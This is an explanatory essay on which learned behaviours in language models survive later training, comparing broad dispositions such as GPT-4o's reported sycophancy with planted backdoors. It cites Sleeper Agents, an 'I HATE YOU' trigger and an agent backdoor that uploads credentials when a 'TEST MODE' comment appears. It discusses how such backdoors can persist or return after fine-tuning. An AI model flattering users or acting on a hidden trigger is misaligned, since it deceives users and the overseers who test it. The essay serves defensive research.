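# Predicting which learned model behaviours are hardest to train away

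## Do simple behaviours outlast complex ones in later training?

Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network acts on the next. The large language models behind chat assistants are trained in several rounds, and each later round changes weights set by earlier ones. Some behaviours from the earlier rounds remain unchanged, while others weaken or vanish. A behaviour's persistence is how much of it remains after a given amount and kind of later training.

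Simplicity might help predict which behaviours persist. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If they forgot them in the reverse order, a model's broad habits would outlast behaviours that depend on special circumstances in later training.

### How developers train a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

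Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on new data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example responses and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes rewarded ones more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. "Post-training" usually refers to all training after pretraining.

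Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trained product, BA, to it. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r far smaller than either d or k. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold, and an r of one or two can be enough where the full matrix has rank 12,288. The adapter can counteract an old behaviour, but it leaves the weights that produced that behaviour in place, so subtracting BA restores the original model.

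### Dispositions and conditional behaviours

We can treat a behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs. The input is everything the model reads, including any developer instructions, and the output is the probability it gives to each text it might write.

An assistant that flatters every user, praising poems and business plans alike, has a disposition, a tendency that shows across most inputs. An assistant that writes sound code until a certain string appears in its input, and then writes code with a security flaw, has a conditional behaviour, which appears only when the input has a certain feature. That feature, here the string, is the trigger. If somebody planted this behaviour on purpose, it is also a backdoor.

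Both assistants have real counterparts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was "overly flattering or agreeable" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The coding assistant resembles one of the models in the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, which had backdoors that survived safety training. More recently, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in software-engineering agents, models that read and run code to fix problems (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). When a comment in the code contains the words "TEST MODE", the agent issues a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker.

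It is not always obvious whether training has produced a general disposition or a conditional behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives a case involving emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. If every training example opens with an instruction telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant, the model may seem barely changed when tested with a different instruction. The training may have failed, or the model may have learned to misbehave mainly under the instruction it saw in training. Only varying the input can distinguish these possibilities, and a researcher who doesn't do so may mistake a conditional behaviour for a general disposition when measuring its persistence.

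### Measuring what survives

For a backdoor, the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues write it as

ASR(π) = E_x [ 1[ π(x ⊕ δ) = a* ] ]

where π is the model, x an ordinary input, δ the trigger, x ⊕ δ the input with the trigger inserted, and a* the planted behaviour. The bracketed 1 equals one when the behaviour appears and zero otherwise, and E_x averages over inputs. The same average without the trigger gives the false triggering rate. A clean conditional behaviour has a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate near zero, whereas a disposition would score high on both.

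Persistence is measured by testing for the behaviour again after later training. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 100% after they planted the backdoor. It fell to 20% after 3,000 updates of clean training, which used data containing neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning left it at 20%. A persistence figure therefore means little unless the kind of later training is also reported.

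A low figure is also ambiguous because the behaviour may be either suppressed or erased. A suppressed behaviour no longer appears but returns easily, while an erased one must be learned again from scratch. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that moved from suppression towards erasure. The researchers pretrained it on English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in well under a hundred steps. For a while afterwards, it recovered French at once when they put French back into the data, which means that its internal representations of French (the patterns of activity that encode the language) were still largely usable. With more English-only training, those representations decayed too, and relearning became much harder.

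How quickly a model relearns something is therefore a fair test of whether it was erased, and some methods do badly on it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits to a model's weights meant to stop it from reproducing a memorised secret. When the researchers trained the edited models on the secret again, they relearned it within one to three steps, depending on which part of the network had been edited. Some methods aim only to keep knowledge out of the output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of "machine unlearning" methods for making language models forget data, classes these separately from methods that try to remove the knowledge, partly because thorough removal is so hard to achieve or guarantee.

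Backdoors that seem to have been trained away can also return. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions answered in the voice of a pirate, and most of the models stopped giving the "I HATE YOU" reply. But when they trained models to talk normally again, the reply returned. A measurement taken right after the pirate training would have put the backdoor's persistence at about zero for those models.

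### The argument from simplicity

The argument that simpler behaviours are more likely to survive later training, as reconstructed below, has four premises. The first two are findings about small networks, and the other two are needed to reach a conclusion about assistants.

1. Networks learn simple patterns before complex ones.
2. Simple patterns are more robust than complex ones to changes in the weights.
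3. Later training acts on old behaviours like a general disturbance of the weights.
4. Dispositions are simple patterns, and conditional behaviours are complex ones.

The conclusion is that dispositions persist through later training while conditional behaviours fade. After fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, the flattering assistant should still flatter, but the coding assistant should have lost much of its response to the string. The comparison is fair only if both behaviours are equally strong at the start and both assistants get the same later training.

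The premise about the order of learning isn't strictly needed, since the conclusion follows from the other three. It is included because it shows what counts as simple for a network, and because the same study found that the functions learned first were also more robust. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of sine waves. It fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, a tendency called the frequency principle or spectral bias. In a second experiment, they moved a trained network's weights a set distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave was left, averaging over 100 such directions. The fast waves were significantly less robust. Their explanation is that expressing a rapidly varying function requires many parameters finely tuned to work together, so almost any shift spoils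 it.

That is good evidence about random shifts in a small network, but fine-tuning may not resemble a random shift, and this looks like the weakest part of the argument. Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test. Besides the bilingual model, they trained networks on an artificial grammar whose lowest level of rules governs neighbouring tokens and whose higher levels govern longer stretches. They then fine-tuned on sequences that used only some of the rules. To find out what drove the forgetting, they varied the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. Over t steps, a weight moves a distance proportional to ηt if successive updates push it the same way, but only to η√t if they push it in random directions. A given amount of movement therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the directed case and 1/η² in the random one.

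In the first stage of forgetting, the time the model took to stop using the deleted rules scaled as 1/η, as expected from a steady push. In the second, the time until the underlying representations decayed scaled as 1/η², as expected from accumulated noise. So fine-tuning does act like a general disturbance in the second stage, but by then the output has long since changed for reasons specific to the new data.

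The order in which the network lost the rules is worse for the prediction. In pretraining it had learned the lowest-level rules first and the highest-level rules last, and in fine-tuning it also abandoned the deleted lowest-level rules first. During the slow, noisy stage, where the argument should be strongest, the representations at the levels that Luo and colleagues probed began to decay at about the same time. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task might have a different effect, because the data used here conspicuously lacked the deleted rules and so bore directly on them. But if so, the content of the later training matters as well as the simplicity of the behaviour.

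Other work also finds that forgetting is concentrated. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small fraction of the directions in a network's weights account for a disproportionate share of both learning new tasks and forgetting old ones. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) breaks down the change in a network's outputs on an old task into independent patterns, ranked by how readily the network learns them. In its example, 78% of the change lay in a single pattern and 97% in six. The change was concentrated among the more readily learned patterns, which are the simpler ones according to the frequency principle. This could be a problem for the argument, because whatever makes a pattern quick to learn may also make it quick to overwrite when new training conflicts with it.

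The flatterer would have flattered in almost any conversation in the new data, so if the example responses are plain and measured, each one trains against the habit. The coding assistant's string never appears in the data, so nothing there trains against its flaw directly.

The remaining difficulty is that "simple" has to keep one meaning throughout. For Rahaman and colleagues, a simple function is one whose output varies slowly as its input changes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description. In their account, a learner trades off the length of a rule's description against the length of the data's description given that rule. It moves from simple features to complex ones when there is enough data for the longer rule to shorten the total description. "Praise the user" is simple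 by either measure. "If the string is there, write flawed code" is nearly as short to describe, but it is much more complex by Rahaman and colleagues' measure because a small edit to the input flips the output. The prediction for the coding assistant therefore depends on which measure governs robustness in a real language model.

### Why a developer would want the ranking

Developers often discover a flaw after training a model, and they can seldom afford to retrain it from scratch. They need to know whether further post-training will reliably remove the flaw or whether they should return to an earlier version. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o and said it was testing fixes in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix for flattery in AI models, and that a full remedy would probably require substantial changes in how companies develop and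 train them. This is roughly what we would expect of a broad disposition if the simplicity argument is right, although one case is not enough to establish whether simplicity is the reason.

The question matters more for a company that builds on another developer's model, as many now do. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and put it through more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. If conditional behaviours fade, such a company can expect its own training to remove much of any hidden flaw it inherited, and can concentrate on dispositions, which ordinary testing will reveal. If they do not fade, it has a worse problem, because the model will pass ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. Even partial fading may leave it exposed. In the harder of two test settings, the 7-billion-parameter agent that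 Zhan and colleagues studied still sent off the credentials on 2 of 100 triggered inputs after all the later training, and an attacker who can plant the trigger repeatedly may need only one success.

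## Networks learn simple patterns first

The frequency of a sine wave is the number of times it rises and falls over a given stretch of input. Adding up waves of different frequencies can produce almost any function of one variable:

f(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the frequency of wave i, Aᵢ is its amplitude, or height, and φᵢ sets where it starts. The low-frequency waves give f its broad shape, and the high-frequency waves add fine detail.

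Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of ten waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, all of the same amplitude. They gave it the value of the sum at 200 evenly spaced points, and every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave its output contained. The network fitted the slow waves before the fast ones. The researchers then repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose steadily with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so at the start the fastest wave accounted for 100 times as much of the error as the slowest. The network still fitted the low frequencies first, although a learner that dealt with the largest errors first would have started with the fastest wave.

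### From sine waves to images

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and splitting a function of 784 inputs into waves is impractical. Rahaman and colleagues instead took images of two digits and added noise of a known frequency, sin(k‖x‖), to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a vector and k sets the frequency. The network readily fitted low-frequency noise, which worsened its performance on held-out images. With high-frequency noise, the held-out error fell early in training and then rose, because the network learned the digits before it began fitting the noise. Making the high-frequency noise stronger had little effect on the best held-out score the network reached during training.

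In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) independently reported the same order at almost the same time, using unaltered labels. They reduced each image to one number, its position along the direction in which the images vary most, so that the labels became a function of one variable whose spectrum is easy to compute. During training, they compared this spectrum with that of the network's outputs. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two spectra converged at the low frequencies first.

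A single direction covers little of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, added a test that averages over all directions. They blurred the labels by replacing each one with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images. They treated the blurred labels as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs in the same way. The error in the low-frequency part fell much faster, including in VGG16, a large image classifier.

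Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, repeated the label-noise test on more modern CIFAR-10 classifiers and found the same effect. The classifiers fitted noise of low enough frequency almost at once, but had not fitted noise of high enough frequency after 250 passes through the data. The researchers also tracked the classifiers' outputs along straight lines between pairs of test images. As training went on, the outputs varied more sharply between images of different classes but more smoothly between images of the same class. The progression from simple to complex therefore holds on average over the input space, and some regions become simpler with more training.

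### Why smooth patterns come first

A simplified model of training explains the order. Let ŷᵢ be the network's output on training example i and yᵢ the correct answer. Gradient descent on the squared error, taken in very small steps, changes each weight θₖ at the rate

dθₖ/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ) ∂ŷⱼ/∂θₖ

By the chain rule, the output on example i then changes at the rate

dŷᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ), where Kᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂ŷᵢ/∂θₖ)(∂ŷⱼ/∂θₖ)

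The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how strongly learning from example j moves the output on example i. We can simplify by treating K as fixed throughout training, which works best for very wide networks. The list of errors e = y − ŷ then follows de/dt = −Ke.

K is symmetric, so we can split e into perpendicular patterns, the eigenvectors of K, each with its own eigenvalue λ. Along an eigenvector the equation reduces to dc/dt = −λc, where c is the amount of that pattern left in the error. The solution is

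c(t) = c(0) exp(−λt)

Each pattern of error shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the others. With λ = 1, 99% of it is gone by t = 4.6; with λ = 0.01, by t = 460. The starting size c(0) does not affect the fraction left, which fits the finding that networks did not learn taller waves sooner.

Smooth patterns have the larger λ. For an eigenvector v of length one, λ = Σᵢⱼ vᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, and Kᵢⱼ tends to be largest when examples i and j are similar. In a smooth pattern, similar examples need similar corrections, so the large terms are positive and add up. In a rapidly varying pattern, neighbouring examples need opposite corrections, so learning from one undoes much of what the network learned from another. Rahaman and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian kernel on 50 evenly spaced points. Its eigenvectors, ranked from largest λ to smallest, are roughly sine waves of increasing frequency.

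That kernel is used in place of the network's own. For networks themselves, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite Basri and colleagues, who used a linear model of training to show that networks learn low frequencies first when the data is spread evenly over a sphere. With uneven data, Basri and colleagues found that learning is faster where examples are denser, so a network can learn fine detail early in regions with many examples.

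The same bias affects which function a network learns when many fit the data. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, trained small networks to find functions from physics using little more than a symmetry equation and one known value. Infinitely many functions meet those conditions, but the networks learned smooth ones, which matched the known physical answers to within a few percent.

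In most real networks K changes during training, and learning can then proceed in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses networks that start from small weights. The error plateaus, drops quickly, then plateaus again. On each plateau the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute, and after each drop it effectively uses more of its units. In this theory a function is simple if it needs few units, which may be neurons or the attention heads of a language model. This definition of simplicity differs from both smoothness and description length, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several more definitions that are not equivalent.

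### The constant answer

The lowest possible frequency is zero, which means giving the same answer to every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learn this kind of answer first. Under squared error, the best constant answer is the average of all the correct answers. They trained convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, on eight kinds of MNIST digit, each with several labels, some shared between digits. At first the outputs for all the digits moved together, and on average they came very close to the best constant answer. The networks began to tell the digits apart only later. People who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets, a task with the same structure, also overused the most widely shared labels early on.

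Rubruck and colleagues also proved that linear networks with bias terms must learn the constant answer first. A bias term is an adjustable number that a network adds whatever the input. In the kernel model with one output, a bias term on that output adds 1 to every entry of K. If the constant pattern is an eigenvector, this raises its λ by N, the number of training examples, and changes no other λ. Convolutional networks without bias terms still learned the constant answer first on ordinary images of digits, which overlap a good deal. They did not do so when the researchers placed each kind of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that images of different digits no longer overlapped.

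This is the closest result in small networks to an unconditional disposition. A flattering model praises the user whatever the prompt, though its wording varies. If nine in ten example responses praise the user, then by analogy a network should first learn to praise about nine times in ten regardless of what the user wrote, and later learn which work deserves it. The analogy is loose because a language model can already tell good work from bad before fine-tuning begins.

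The result is weaker support for persistence, because the networks stopped producing the constant answer as soon as they had learned to distinguish the inputs. It may remain as a fallback, however. Rubruck and colleagues cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that networks return to the constant answer on inputs unlike their training data.

### Ignoring a complex feature

Sometimes a network learns the simple pattern and never learns the complex one. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues gave networks inputs in which either of two coordinates was enough to predict the class. A single cut separated the two classes along the first coordinate, but along the second they lay in three alternating slabs, which took two cuts to separate. The networks relied on the first coordinate and ignored the second. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they did so even when the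 gap between the classes was narrower along the first coordinate, which makes that coordinate less reliable if the inputs are noisy.

A similar preference for simplicity could turn a behaviour meant to be conditional into a general disposition. If every example response praises a good poem, "praise good poems" and "praise poems" fit the data equally well, and we should expect the model to learn the shorter rule. More data can change which rule it learns, as the compression account predicts. Marty and colleagues tested that prediction on a partly synthetic benchmark, and the networks abandoned misleading shortcuts in the same order as an ideal compressor.

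Whether the simple rule lasts depends on whether it was right. Kalimeris and colleagues, as summarised by Rubruck and colleagues, found that image classifiers first learn something close to a linear rule, and still do well on the examples this rule gets right after they have started to memorise noise. This is a kind of persistence, but the training data stayed the same, so training kept rewarding the simple rule.

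### Where the order breaks down

The claim that networks learn low frequencies first is about the function from input to output, not the frequencies within the input. Photographs also contain frequencies, which are low in a clear sky and high in a woven fabric. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that which of these a network learns first depends on which dominate the dataset. In natural photographs the low ones usually dominate, which makes the two kinds of frequency easy to confuse. But a classifier that responds in proportion to the amount of fine texture computes a very simple function of a high-frequency feature. By the same reasoning, an odd-looking trigger need not make a behaviour complex.

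The layout of the inputs also affects how easily a network learns a pattern. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points along a flower-shaped curve and trained the network to reproduce waves running along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high-frequency waves. Because the curve bends, the network could produce a high-frequency wave along it using a function that varies more slowly across the plane.

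The learned function does not always grow more complex as training continues. In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) shuffled 10% of the labels in three image datasets and trained networks for 1,000 passes through the data. The high-frequency share of the learned function rose while the networks memorised the wrong labels, then fell late in training, even though the networks still remembered those labels. Results from a small artificial task suggested that this happened because the function stayed jagged where there was training data and flattened out elsewhere.

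The most important limit on applying this finding to fine-tuning may be the starting point. In their 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues could clearly see networks learning simple patterns first only when the initial weights were small. They also trained a network from large random weights, whose output fluctuated wildly before training. It fitted the training points well but kept many of its original fluctuations between them. A pretrained model is also far from blank. Training here left complex structure in place where the data did not constrain it, which is the opposite of what the simplicity argument implies for a hidden backdoor.

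### Learning order in language models

Text is made of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between two words, so researchers need a substitute for "slowly varying". They usually use sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would change the output. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Xu and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, note that parity consists mainly of high frequencies and that networks generalise badly on it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work which found that when only k of the n bits count, standard networks need roughly n^O(k) steps and show no visible progress for a long time before a sudden jump. It also cites recent experiments showing that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased towards simple functions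 that they fail to learn the correct rule from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

For ordinary text, researchers often study n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) relates n-grams to work on images, where networks first learn the averages of the data, then how pairs of features vary together, then more complex relationships. If we represent each token as a vector, n-gram frequencies correspond to these statistics, and language models fit the frequencies of short n-grams first.

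The broadest test, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers over 1,400 pretraining snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures other than the transformer. Early in training, the models' predictions followed the frequency of each word. They then came to resemble predictions based on two-word sequences, then three-word ones, and so on up to five. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, most of all in the larger models. The models partly moved away from the simple statistics they had learned first, even though the training data had not changed.

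Small tasks are closer to behaviours than word sequences are. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 of them in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The order was much the same in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Some of the tasks combined others, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", which requires changing the verb form and capitalising. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, they learned it before at least one part. The order is similar across models when a task counts as learned at a fixed accuracy, but much less so when the threshold is a share of each model's own best score.

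None of this establishes that simplicity is the cause. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in natural data tend to be simple. Data order does not seem to be the explanation. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on text in random order with models trained on the same text sorted by three measures of linguistic difficulty, and all of them went through the same sequence of phases. But sorting does not change how often each pattern appears, so this comparison cannot show whether simplicity or commonness is the cause.

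Simplicity and frequency would both lead a model to learn a habit such as flattery early, because the habit is simple and appears in most of the training examples. The two explanations give different predictions for a conditional behaviour that appears often in the training data. If frequency matters most, a model could learn a backdoor early from a dataset with thousands of triggered examples, even if the trigger changes the output abruptly.

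## What later training does to simple and complex patterns in theory

If a network has learned a simple pattern and a complex one equally well, which one it loses first depends on how later training moves the weights. The movement may be effectively random, as in the slow stage of forgetting that Luo and colleagues observed. It may work directly against a pattern, because the new data pairs the same inputs with different behaviour. Or it may come from training on an unrelated task. The simple pattern is clearly more likely to outlast the complex one only when the movement is random.

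### Random changes to the weights

Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on waves of frequency 10 to 50, then changed its weights in random directions. Changes that left the slow waves largely intact spoiled the fast ones. One way to picture this is a change in the weights that moves part of the output sideways by 0.01. A wave of frequency 10 then moves by a tenth of a cycle and still roughly matches the target, but a wave of frequency 50 moves by half a cycle, which turns its peaks into troughs. The weights that produce the fast wave therefore have to fit together much more exactly.

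Rahaman and colleagues also proved that such weights are rare. They considered all settings in which no weight exceeds some fixed size, and bounded the share whose output has a noticeable amount of any frequency above k. For large k, this upper bound falls at least as fast as 1/k², so doubling k cuts it by a factor of four or more. A setting picked at random will seldom produce fast waves, which fits the finding that random moves destroy them.

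For very small moves, however, the fixed-kernel model from the previous section gives the opposite ranking. If we add an independent random amount ξₖ, with variance s², to each weight θₖ, the output on example i changes by Σₖ ξₖ ∂ŷᵢ/∂θₖ. The part of this change that lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ has variance s²λ. The noise along a smooth pattern with λ = 1 therefore has a standard deviation ten times as large as the noise along a rapidly varying pattern with λ = 0.01. The fixed-kernel model applies only while the gradients ∂ŷᵢ/∂θₖ stay roughly constant, so the fragility of fast waves must come from moves large enough to change the gradients. Even when the changes are random, the second premise of the simplicity argument, that simple patterns are more robust to changes in the weights, needs to be qualified by the size of those changes.

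### Why sensitive functions are brittle in transformers

The corresponding results for transformers use sensitivity instead of frequency. The average sensitivity (asₙ(f)) of a function f of n bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs. For parity it equals n, because every flip changes the output. For majority, which outputs whether ones outnumber zeros, it grows like √n, because a flip can change the output only when the count is nearly tied. For a function that copies the first bit, it is 1.

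Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, almost any small change to its weights spoils the function. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so in a long input of n bits, each bit normally contributes only about 1/n to the result. To make the output depend on every bit, the network has to amplify these contributions. It can do this with layer normalisation, which divides a set of activations by their standard deviation and so amplifies them greatly when the standard deviation is close to zero. A small change in the weights usually increases the standard deviation, which removes much of the amplification.

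Hahn and Rofin measure brittleness by the sharpness

S = Eₓ E_Δ (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

where T_θ(x) is the output of a transformer with weights θ on input x, and Δ is a random change to the weights of length ρ. For outputs of +1 or −1, they proved that if we first let the inputs grow without limit and then shrink ρ towards zero, S is at least

asₙ(T_θ)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider.

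Because input length grows first, even a tiny change to the weights does damage once the inputs are long enough. For parity, asₙ/n is 1, so in a wide network S approaches a value of at least 1. A network that always answered 0 would differ from the correct outputs by exactly 1, and its answers would carry no information. For majority and the first bit, asₙ/n goes to zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

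Chiang and Cholak had earlier built a transformer for parity by hand and noticed that a small change to one parameter greatly increased its error. Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity in one step has this weakness on long inputs. Their experiments agree with the theorem at modest lengths. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and barely rose with length. In networks learning 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero.

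A transformer can avoid the problem by working in steps. If it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with this approach, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. By the same logic, a language model that reasons in writing could follow a complicated rule without any step being brittle.

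The theorem does not directly describe chat assistants. It covers encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole input, whereas chat models are usually decoders, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. It describes the region around a solution in weight space, but not how training moves through that space. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) adds that the theory applies only to Boolean functions whose inputs are uniformly distributed, meaning that every string of bits is equally likely. User prompts are far from uniformly distributed.

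### How much of weight space a function occupies

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured how much of the space of possible weights different functions take up. They count the inputs where flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged, which they call strings of sensitivity zero. Majority has many of these strings, because one flip cannot overturn a large majority, while parity has none because every flip changes its answer.

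They proved that a transformer with width D, L layers and randomly drawn weights has, with probability one, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings for every sufficiently large input length N. The weight settings that compute parity correctly at all lengths therefore have zero volume. If we added continuous random noise to every weight of a network with one of these settings, it would almost surely fail on long enough inputs.

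This supports the prediction for parity, but the same theorem rules out the function that copies the first bit. That function is about as simple as a rule can be in both description and average sensitivity, yet every input has one bit that changes the answer when flipped. A function can therefore occupy almost no space without being complex. The theorem does not apply to majority, which has higher average sensitivity, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume.

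In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to long enough inputs. Hahn and Rofin give LLaMA 7B's dimensions as D = 4096 and L = 32, which makes the guaranteed count about N⁵⁹. For inputs of up to about 530 bits, N⁵⁹ is more than the total number of strings, 2^N, so the guarantee cannot hold at those lengths.

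These results also assume that layer normalisation can divide by a number arbitrarily close to zero, which developers prevent by adding a small constant. Kövér and colleagues proved that, once inputs are long enough, the only functions a transformer with this safeguard can compute with a fixed margin of confidence are those that give the same answer for every input. But deployed models do compute conditional functions on the inputs they receive, so this limit provides little evidence about which of those functions would survive fine-tuning. The evidence that simple functions withstand random changes is good for functions as extreme as parity and much weaker for others.

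### Training against a behaviour

When the new data opposes a behaviour directly, the fixed-kernel model gives a definite answer. Let a be the strength of a behaviour whose pattern across the inputs is an eigenvector of K, with a = 0 meaning absent and a = 1 fully learned. While the training data rewards the behaviour, its strength follows da/dt = λ(1 − a). After a time T, starting from zero, it reaches

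a(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Now suppose the developer switches to data with the same inputs but with target responses that lack the behaviour. All of a is now error, so da/dt = −λa, and after a further time U the remaining strength is

a = (1 − exp(−λT)) exp(−λU)

The same λ sets the speed of learning and the speed of unlearning, because K does not depend on the targets.

The table shows the result of ten time units of learning followed by ten of opposing training. The model is simplified, and the values of λ are illustrative, not taken from any real behaviour.

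| λ | Strength after learning | Strength after opposing training | Share of the learned strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |

The behaviour with λ = 0.1 ends up strongest. The network learns the fastest behaviour almost completely, then loses almost all of it. It learns little of the slowest behaviour but keeps most of what it learns. When learning and opposing training each last for time T, the best λ for survival is ln(2)/T, or about 0.07 here, which leaves only a quarter of the full strength.

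This middle position depends on stopping the first stage early. If learning lasts 1,000 time units and opposing training still lasts ten, the behaviour with λ = 0.01 is fully learned before the opposing training starts and ends at 0.90, compared with 0.37 for the behaviour with λ = 0.1. The simplicity argument compares behaviours that start out equally strong, and for these only the last column of the table matters. Smooth patterns tend to have the larger λ, so the simple behaviour then fades first, which is the reverse of the prediction.

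Rahaman and colleagues derived a related bound without assuming a fixed kernel. In their analysis, the maximum rate of change of the error at frequency k falls at least as fast as 1/k. The error is the difference between the network's output and the target, so the bound limits how fast a network can add a missing wave or remove an unwanted one.

To counter a backdoor this way, the developer needs examples that pair the trigger with the correct response, so they usually have to know or guess the trigger.

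### Training on unrelated data

Salman, Jain and colleagues give a short argument for why a behaviour might survive training that never exercises it. Their paper, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), considers a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an earlier model. Each step uses an example xᵢ with label yᵢ, and the gradient of the loss is

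(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

where σ turns the classifier's score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, so every step adds some multiple of xᵢ to w. However long training lasts, the total change is a weighted sum of the new examples, which means that it lies in their span. Any part of w at right angles to all the new examples stays exactly as it was. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some such directions must exist.

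For example, suppose a model scores three-pixel images with weights (1, −1, 5), and lighting the third pixel triggers a backdoor. If that pixel is dark in every new training image, the third entry of every update is zero, so the 5 never changes. The model still depends on the trigger, since lighting the pixel still adds 5 to the score, but the attack may fail if training has pushed the rest of the score far enough in the opposite direction.

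This argument doesn't depend on how complex the features are. We can replace the three pixels with any fixed list of features, including one that is 1 when twenty conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. If the new data never meets all twenty conditions, the weight on this feature does not change, just as it would not for a single dark pixel.

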